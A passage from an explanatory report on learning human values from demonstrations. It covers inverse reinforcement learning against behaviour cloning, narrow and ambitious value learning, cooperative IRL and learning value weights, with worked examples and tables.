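where Rmax is the size of the largest reward. The corresponding limit for SCIRL, an IRL method, has extra terms for errors in estimating the features that the expert collects. On this basis, estimating a reward seems only to add errors. But both results are upper limits, and comparing them doesn't show which method loses less in practice. With the discount factor of 0.99 that the researchers used in their experiments, the limit for cloning is 20,000 · Rmax · ε. No policy can lose more than 200 · Rmax, so the limit is uninformative once the clone differs from the expert on 1% of states.

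The experiments gave a different picture. Piot and colleagues generated 100 random environments with 50 to 100 states and 5 to 10 actions. They compared a form of behaviour cloning with SCIRL and another IRL method, using demonstrations of 50 to 500 steps. The results depended on the kind of reward the expert was pursuing:

- When every combination of state and action had its own random reward, cloning did better as the data increased.
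- When at most one combination in fifty had a reward, the IRL methods improved and cloning got slightly worse.
- When the reward depended only on the state, the IRL methods improved further and did better than cloning.

Piot and colleagues suggest that when rewards are everywhere, the best action depends little on the distant future. A mistake does little harm because the next state offers similar rewards, while an IRL method must estimate many rewards. When rewards are rare, one wrong step can lead away from the only states that have them, so a learner benefits from knowing where those states are.

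They then made 50 altered versions of each environment by changing the transition probabilities. For comparison, they included the expert's original policy, which shows how well a perfect copy would do. With rare rewards or rewards that depended only on the state, the IRL methods did better than this policy once they had enough data. With random rewards everywhere, cloning remained the better choice.

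This supports the idea that a learned reward can be useful after a change, even though Skalse and Abate found no general guarantee of transfer. However, the changes were mild. Each action could still lead to the same states as before, only with different probabilities, so no routes opened or closed. The rewards also stayed in place, so the tests did not cover a change like moving the coffee machine. The IRL methods planned with the full transition model of each altered environment, which the clone did not use.

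The experiments didn't include clustered policies, and the environments would have been a poor test of them. Each action led to randomly chosen states, so there were no neighbouring states in which similar behaviour would make sense.

### Detecting a change in behaviour

A partition could help in value learning without explaining the expert's aims. For example, it might help detect when someone starts to behave differently. Šošić and colleagues propose fault and fraud detection as applications, but they didn't test either.

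Suppose the cluster of cells 1 to 3 contains 12 steps to the right, and the expert then steps left in cell 3 on three visits in a row. With a uniform prior over controllers, the existing controller gives these three steps a probability of 1/15 × 2/16 × 3/17 = 1/680. A new controller gives them 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5 = 1/10, so the steps are 68 times as likely under a new controller. If the model had treated cell 3 separately, with only four earlier steps to the right, they would be 8.4 times as likely. Sharing data within a cluster therefore makes the change easier to detect.

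But behaviour and aims can change independently. Moving the machine to cell 2 would set off the alarm even though the expert still wants coffee. An expert who gave up coffee but kept going to cell 4 for the view would not set it off. The alarm can show that a value-learning system's old conclusions need checking, but a person or another method then has to find out what changed.

### Proposing segments for inverse reinforcement learning

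Cluster boundaries could also help decide where to divide demonstrations before inferring a reward for each part. Šošić and colleagues say only that their learned representation could support "further reasoning", and they didn't test this use.

In the corridor, treating each cluster as a separate segment would make the aim harder to find. As in the subgoal example, the steps on each side of the machine fit several goals when taken alone, and only the decision to stay in cell 4 identifies the goal by itself. A recording that ended just before the expert reached the machine would lack that decision, but the steps from both sides together would still rule out every goal except cell 4.

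An IRL method that starts from these segments must therefore be able to merge them. It must also be able to split them, since the same steps to the right may serve different aims on different days. The subgoal models form their clusters by comparing goals from the start. Researchers have tested those models, but the results don't show that a partition based on actions would be a good starting point.

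### Choosing what to ask the expert

A third use is to show where more demonstrations would help. This worked in simulation for the later subgoal model of Šošić and colleagues, but it is only a proposal for the partition of a clustered local-policy model. The system could request demonstrations near a boundary that moves from one posterior sample to the next, or in places where the controller is based on very few actions.

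Such requests would improve predictions of the expert's actions but might not reveal the expert's aims. With enough demonstrations in the original corridor, the system could predict the expert's action in every cell and still be unable to distinguish a reward for cell 4 from a reward for being at the machine.

No number of further demonstrations in the original corridor would favour either explanation, so it would be better to request a demonstration in which the two explanations predict different actions. The partition can help us choose one, because the behaviour changes exactly where the machine stands. Suppose someone moves the machine to cell 2 and the expert starts in cell 3. Under the noisy-choice model with α = 1, the probability of a step left is 0.63 if the expert wants to be at the machine and 0.11 if the expert wants to be in cell 4. That step would therefore favour the first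 explanation by about 5.5 to 1.

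## Can demonstrations reveal human values?

How much information a system needs about a person depends on what the system will do with it. A robot that fetches coffee needs only a rough estimate of one goal, but a system that plans a city for people has to predict what they would want in situations none of them has faced.

### Narrow and ambitious value learning

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes the two ends of this range in *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, an online essay on Arbital. An ambitious system learns what a person wants in the very long term. It could go on pursuing those goals after the person's death, and for months or years it might take steps the person would never have thought of. A narrow system learns the person's current subgoals, such as making an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. It may correct what the person would recognise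 as mistakes, but otherwise keeps to the person's short-term goals.

Rohin Shah's definition in *What is narrow value learning?* (2019) is slightly different. He calls value learning narrow if it produces the behaviour people want in a limited domain, without being expected to work in novel circumstances. This includes plain imitation, so a clustered local-policy model can count as narrow value learning even though it contains no subgoals of the kind Christiano has in mind. Shah thinks the two definitions describe the same thing, because a very good imitator would have to learn the subgoals anyway.

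According to Shah, nearly all IRL research is narrow. The early algorithms are designed to match the features of the demonstrations, and even AIRL is meant to generalise only a little. A reader commenting on his post gives one reason to learn a reward anyway. Suppose an expert uses method X half the time and method Y half the time, and the learner can manage only X. A learner that copies the expert will attempt Y on half its runs and fail, whereas one that infers a reward can identify X as good enough and use it every time.

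### Why complete data would not be enough

Christiano examines how hard the ambitious version is by simplifying it as much as he can. He assumes the learner has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner must then find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He calls this the easy goal inference problem, and thinks researchers have made very little progress on it.

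The table would show, for example, how often the expert in the corridor stops to check a phone. A system meant to do better than the expert has to decide whether stopping is a lapse or something the expert wants, and the table is consistent with either.

Engineers normally improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but here the predictions are already perfect. The decision depends on the error model, the part of the behavioural model that describes how people fall short of their aims. The system drops whatever the error model treats as a mistake and keeps the rest, so Christiano calls the error model "the main affair". (Mindermann and Armstrong's planners and rewards make the same difficulty precise.)

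Christiano also doubts that a good error model exists. The usual models add random noise to rational choice, but human decisions come from many messy processes shaped by evolution. The most principled answer to what the brain optimises might be reproductive success, which is not what anyone means by their values. He expects that describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals would be about as hard as describing human behaviour completely.

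He makes an exception for narrow domains, where people act roughly rationally and a simple error model is roughly right. This can work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for running a company. Better models of planning can extend the exception to more domains. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models a person who plans a little, acts, and then plans again. Such a planner's plans sometimes fail, so the method can infer a goal even from actions that don't reach it. The researchers still have to decide in advance what kind of planner the person is.

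In the Arbital essay, Christiano argues that narrow value learning may go further than it seems to, for three reasons:

- People have some clear instrumental goals, such as staying in control of their AI systems and understanding the world better. A system could pursue these with all its ingenuity without settling what people ultimately want.
- A system could help people deliberate, by removing errors that they would recognise. The result of long deliberation could then serve as a definition of what they value.
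- People with capable assistants could carry out very sophisticated plans, even if each assistant only helps with short-term goals.

The first of these depends on learning a robust idea of "meaningful control". Recordings of people using today's machines may not show what controlling a far more capable one would require. Christiano answers that the system can keep collecting data and asking questions as its relationship with people changes. He expects this to simplify the problem of controlling very capable systems, though he says nobody yet understands the connection well.

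### From familiar situations to unfamiliar ones

De Font-Reaulx gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in his bedroom, a preference he has never demonstrated because he has never had the chance to run away from one. Statistics about other people can fill some gaps, as when a music service recommends a band that a listener has never heard. They help less with highly personal circumstances, and not at all with events that have never happened to anyone.

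His solution is to infer values from other values. He is confident that a stranger would not want the scorpion either, because it threatens things that almost everyone wants, such as health. In the same way, someone called Miriam values a flu vaccination because she wants to avoid flu. De Font-Reaulx writes the value of an outcome o as its intrinsic value r(o) plus its effects on other outcomes x:

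V(o) = r(o) + Σₓ [P(x | o) − P(x | not o)] · [V(x) − V(not x)]

The first bracket is how much o changes the probability of x, according to the person's own beliefs. The second is how much the person prefers x to happen.

Suppose Miriam believes that a flu vaccine cuts her risk of flu from 10% to 4%, and that getting it is 3 units of trouble. If she gets it for the sake of her health, avoiding flu must be worth at least 3/0.06 = 50 units to her. A company then invents a nasal spray that cuts the risk by 5 percentage points. An assistant can work out that the spray is worth at least 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 units to her, even though nobody has seen her choose one. An ordinary IRL method might instead have assigned a reward to being vaccinated, which would be no help in predicting her choices about sprays.

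The prediction's accuracy depends on how well the assistant knows Miriam's beliefs. If she thinks the vaccine removes the whole 10% risk, the same choice shows only that avoiding flu is worth 30 units, and the lower limit for the spray drops to 1.5. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what to do when a belief is false. Someone may smoke only because they think it is harmless, and an assistant then has to choose between what the person wants and what they would want if they knew smoking was harmful.

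This reply works well when a new situation affects things people already value. It explains why a system could predict that people do not want an unprecedented catastrophe. It helps much less when the new question is about the basic values themselves. Christiano mentions which creatures we should care about, and population ethics, which includes whether it is good to create more people. Shah worries that people have not yet developed the criteria for judging a truly novel situation. If so, there is no settled answer to infer from their old values.

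Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, adds that AI systems can create such situations themselves. Suppose an assistant learns to obtain consent, which during training means explicit approval. It later becomes so close to its users that they approve things they would have refused from a stranger. Their explicit approval is no longer a reliable sign of free choice, but the training data did not distinguish the two. Retraining on new preferences may not help if people still express them in the old terms.

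But people can notice the difference and start to reflect it in what they say and do. A system that is still learning could then use this new evidence. Spizzirri mainly criticizes specifications that have stopped changing, but he accepts that a fixed one is often adequate for a limited tool under outside supervision.

### Facts about behaviour and norms for action

Another of Spizzirri's arguments goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that facts alone cannot establish what anyone ought to do. A record that someone chose A over B is a fact. The choice may reflect a moral commitment, a whim, pressure or a misunderstanding, and collecting more records does not establish which of these should guide a machine.

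A defender of value learning can reply that the designers supply the norm, which is to help people get what they value, so the machine does not have to derive it from facts. The data only have to show what people value. De Font-Reaulx treats values as psychological facts in this sense. Cooperative IRL, explained two parts later, takes the same approach. It gives the robot the fixed objective of maximising the human's reward but leaves it uncertain about what that reward is.

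Spizzirri answers that this only moves the gap, because assuming that a person has a utility function is itself a normative commitment. He is right that designers can't avoid such choices. In the smoker example, they have to decide whether "what people value" means people's present wishes or their better-informed ones. In *Machines learning values*, Petersen (2020) treats the question of which values a machine should learn as a separate, ethical problem. A system can still learn what people want, but Hume's point means that someone has to choose which of those wants count, because demonstrations can't determine which ones should.

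Spizzirri's objection to utility functions comes from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy often have no common measure. A utility function gives every outcome a number and so ranks every pair of outcomes. If Berlin is right, some of those rankings are arbitrary, and better data will not correct them because there are no correct weights for the values.

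Designers can keep a separate score for each value. Spizzirri replies that this only postpones the problem, because the system eventually has to choose. It can use hidden weights, pick arbitrarily or ask a person, but he thinks asking about every decision would take too much human time.

But a system that is uncertain about the weights does not have to ask every time. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give an example of two routes for a car journey, scored for efficiency and sustainability, and this report adds a third route.

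| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability |
|---|---|---|
| city centre | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 |
| detour | −2.3 | −2.2 |

The detour is worse than the motorway on both counts, so the system can reject it whatever the weights are. The city centre is better than the motorway only if efficiency gets more than 8/11 of the total weight, or about 73%. If the system is confident that the driver's weight on efficiency is below this, it can take the motorway. It needs to ask the driver only if it is unsure.

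This reduces the number of questions, but it treats the weights as unknown, whereas Berlin claims that they may not exist. When the robot cannot ask, it does best by acting on the average of the weights it considers possible, as in Bayesian IRL. It then makes the kind of trade-off that Berlin would call arbitrary. But people also have to make such choices, so the objection does not show that a machine would choose worse than a person.

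### Behaviour at work

Many demonstrations come from people doing a job, whose behaviour depends on their role, the rules and the pay as well as on what they care about. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compares value learning with the principal–agent problem in economics, in which an employer tries to set incentives that lead an employee to serve the employer's interests. Badly chosen incentives produce behaviour that neither the employer nor the employee values. If a call centre pays staff for each call they answer, they may cut calls short, and a learner that observes them may infer that they dislike talking to customers.

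The natural reply is to include the rules and the pay in the model. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest doing this by including the consequences of breaking a rule in the transition model. Suppose a firefighter stays outside a burning building because the rules forbid entry. Breaking the rule has a 60% chance of leading to a punishment that lowers the firefighter's reward by 5 units, so entering carries an expected penalty of 3 units. A learner whose model includes the punishment can infer only that the firefighter's own wish to enter is worth less than 3 units. A learner whose model omits it may infer that the firefighter would prefer to stay outside even without the rule.

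Modelling the rule prevents a false conclusion, but the firefighter may still care about entering a great deal or not at all. Watching the same person in a place with a different rule would narrow this down. But it would not show whether the firefighter obeys the first rule out of fear of punishment or out of respect for the role, and such respect is itself a value.

### When the expert knows that a robot is learning

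The experts so far have acted as if nobody were learning from them. Someone who wants to teach a robot to make coffee would do more than make a cup efficiently. They would show where the spare coffee is and what to do if someone leaves the pot on the heat, and let the robot try for itself. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues at Berkeley included this in the problem by treating it as a game for two players, a human and a robot:

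1. Chance determines the starting state s and a number or list of numbers θ, which fixes the reward function. Both players know how likely each θ is, but only the human sees which one it is.
2. At each step, both players see the state and choose their actions.
3. Both receive the same reward, R(s, human's action, robot's action; θ), and see what the other did. The state then changes and they repeat step 2.

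The human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, because both receive more reward when the robot is better informed. The game contains no separate bonus for teaching or learning.

Finding the best pair of policies is usually extremely hard when each player has private information. In this game the only private information is θ, so *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* can turn the search into a planning problem for a single agent that cannot see the whole state. The robot only has to keep track of the state and its belief about θ. With six cells and ten possible rewards, this problem has only 60 hidden states, but the planner has to consider every belief the robot might hold about the ten rewards. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* notes that exact solutions are hard to obtain in practice, and regards the game mainly as a theoretical tool and a basis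 for practical methods.

The paper also proves that an expert demonstration can be the wrong way to teach. In its example, a human and a robot make office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ to the human and each staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items in any combination, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human likes staples slightly more. An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples. If the robot expects such an expert and starts by treating every θ as equally likely, it concludes only that θ is below 0.5. It then acts on the average of the remaining values, 0.25, and makes 90 staples. The table compares this with what happens when the human makes one of each.

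| Human makes | Worth to the human | Robot assumes | Robot makes | Worth to the human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | θ = 0.25 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | θ = 0.5 | 50 of each | 50 | 51.00 |

The human gives up 0.02 on the first turn to gain 4.1 on the second. By the same calculation, making one of each is best whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. An expert who ignored the robot would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

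The example proves that teaching can beat expert behaviour, although here it only raises the total, averaged over all values of θ, from 69 to about 69.3. A simulated navigation task gives a better idea of when teaching matters. A simulated human steered a robot around a grid. The robot inferred a reward by maximum entropy IRL, then acted alone from a random position. The expert went straight to the place with the highest reward and stayed there. The teacher also visited other good places, much as someone who likes both the coffee and the armchair in cell 3 might sit down briefly on the way.

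Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, with either 3 or 10 features, teaching led to better rewards and behaviour by the robot. Teaching worked best when the robot expected the human to be moderately reliable. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration. If it expects perfection, it predicts the same path for many different rewards, so the human cannot show which one is right.

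The simulated teacher knew how the robot learned and could predict what it would infer, but real people have to guess. In *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) object that earlier work on teaching in this game let the human read the robot's belief directly. In their version, the human keeps a set of guesses about what the robot believes. Each time the robot acts, the human gives more weight to the guesses that explain its action well. The human then chooses an action with some randomness, favouring actions that work well given the estimated belief, including their effect on what the robot will learn.

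Li and colleagues report that, in two cooperative tasks, this brought the robot closer to the human's preferences than three standard methods did. The human's choices have to be reliable enough to distinguish one preference from another, or the robot never identifies the right one. The algorithm models the human with a formula, so success in the game is not evidence that people estimate a robot's beliefs in this way. When the robot plans, it also assumes the human's estimate of its belief is already correct.

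Cooperative IRL gives the learner better evidence, but it leaves the harder questions about values open. It assumes that the human knows θ from the start and that θ never changes. Ana, the park manager who was unsure whether wildlife or visitors ultimately matter, has no such θ to teach. The designer also chooses the possible values of θ, and the robot cannot learn a reward outside that set, however long it updates its belief.

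### Learning what values mean and how much they weigh

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use "grounding" for what a value such as sustainability means in a particular domain, and "value system" for the weights an agent gives to the values. They assume that all agents in a society share the same groundings but weight the values differently.

For the groundings, the method uses comparisons. For each value, it takes pairs of action sequences with a number y that expresses how much better the first serves that value than the second:

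y = exp(A₁) / (exp(A₁) + exp(A₂))

A₁ and A₂ are the scores of the two sequences. For the city-centre and motorway routes above, y is 0.57 for efficiency and 0.31 for sustainability. A simple ranking would show that each route wins on one value, but not by how much. The margins are needed to work out that the motorway is better overall for a driver who cares twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability. A neural network learns to reproduce these numbers by giving a reward to each step. IRL then finds the weights on the learned rewards that explain an agent's behaviour.

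In one of the two simulations, firefighters in a high-rise building weigh professionalism, meaning good and safe practice, against proximity, meaning saving as many lives as possible no matter what. The simulation has 1,200 states, and its groundings came from 10,000 comparisons per value. In the other simulation, drivers cross a 714-segment part of the Shanghai road network and weigh sustainability, comfort and efficiency. Its groundings came from 7,000 comparisons per value.

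The method learned the groundings well. When Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues combined the learned values using various weights, the combinations ranked at least 98.7% of random pairs correctly for the firefighters and all of them for the drivers. The method also recovered the weights of all six simulated firefighters almost exactly. For the ten drivers, it reproduced the routes perfectly but got some of the weights wrong. The weights in the table are for sustainability, comfort and efficiency, in that order.

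| True weights | Learned weights | Random pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.15, 0.41, 0.45 | 95.0% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.54, 0.32, 0.14 | 97.8% |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 99.8% |

The first driver doesn't care about sustainability at all, but the method gives sustainability a weight of 0.15. Fast roads in the simulation also save fuel, so a driver in a hurry and a driver who wants to save fuel often choose the same route. The mistake does little harm as long as fast roads save fuel. If the driver bought a car that used more fuel on fast roads, an assistant with the learned weights might choose slower routes to save fuel, which the driver doesn't care about.

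Even correct weights are easy to misread, because they depend on the units. If the designer measured time in minutes instead of hours, the weight for efficiency would have to be 60 times smaller to describe the same driver.

All the agents and comparisons were simulated, and the method learned the weights from the agents' exact policies instead of from a limited number of recorded journeys. The agents also fitted the method's assumptions. They combined their values using simple weights, and considered anything else, such as their own needs, only to break ties. People at work often put those other considerations first and use their values only to break ties. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues have tried a related method on real data about single choices, but not yet on real data about sequences of actions.

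### Demonstrations, comparisons and stated principles

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues used comparisons for the groundings because an expert's best behaviour does not show how the alternatives rank, whereas a single comparison can rank two of them. Comparisons can also let a system surpass its teacher because, as Shah points out, people can often recognise a good performance they could not manage themselves.

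Comparisons take more of an expert's time than observation does, and people may misjudge options they have only imagined. Stating principles takes even less time than observation, and principles can cover situations that have never occurred, but they rarely settle conflicts. Spizzirri's example is "be helpful and harmless", which leaves open what to do when help might cause harm.

The table shows how Miriam might provide each kind of evidence about avoiding flu.

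| Evidence | Example | What it adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | She gets vaccinated, at a cost of 3 units of trouble. | She will bear a real cost. | She may be doing it for her health or because her employer requires it. |
| Comparison | She says she would prefer a sore arm for two days to a week of flu. | It ranks outcomes that she may never have had to choose between. | She might choose differently when the time comes. |
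| Stated principle | "I avoid illness if it isn't too much trouble." | It gives a reason, which also applies to the new nasal spray. | It does not state how much trouble is too much. |

Each kind of evidence can fill gaps left by the others. The principle makes it more likely that Miriam got vaccinated for her health, and the vaccination gives a rough idea of how much trouble she will accept. But the three can also conflict. If Miriam says she wants to stop smoking but keeps buying cigarettes, an assistant that trusts her words will hide the cigarettes, while one that trusts her behaviour will order more.
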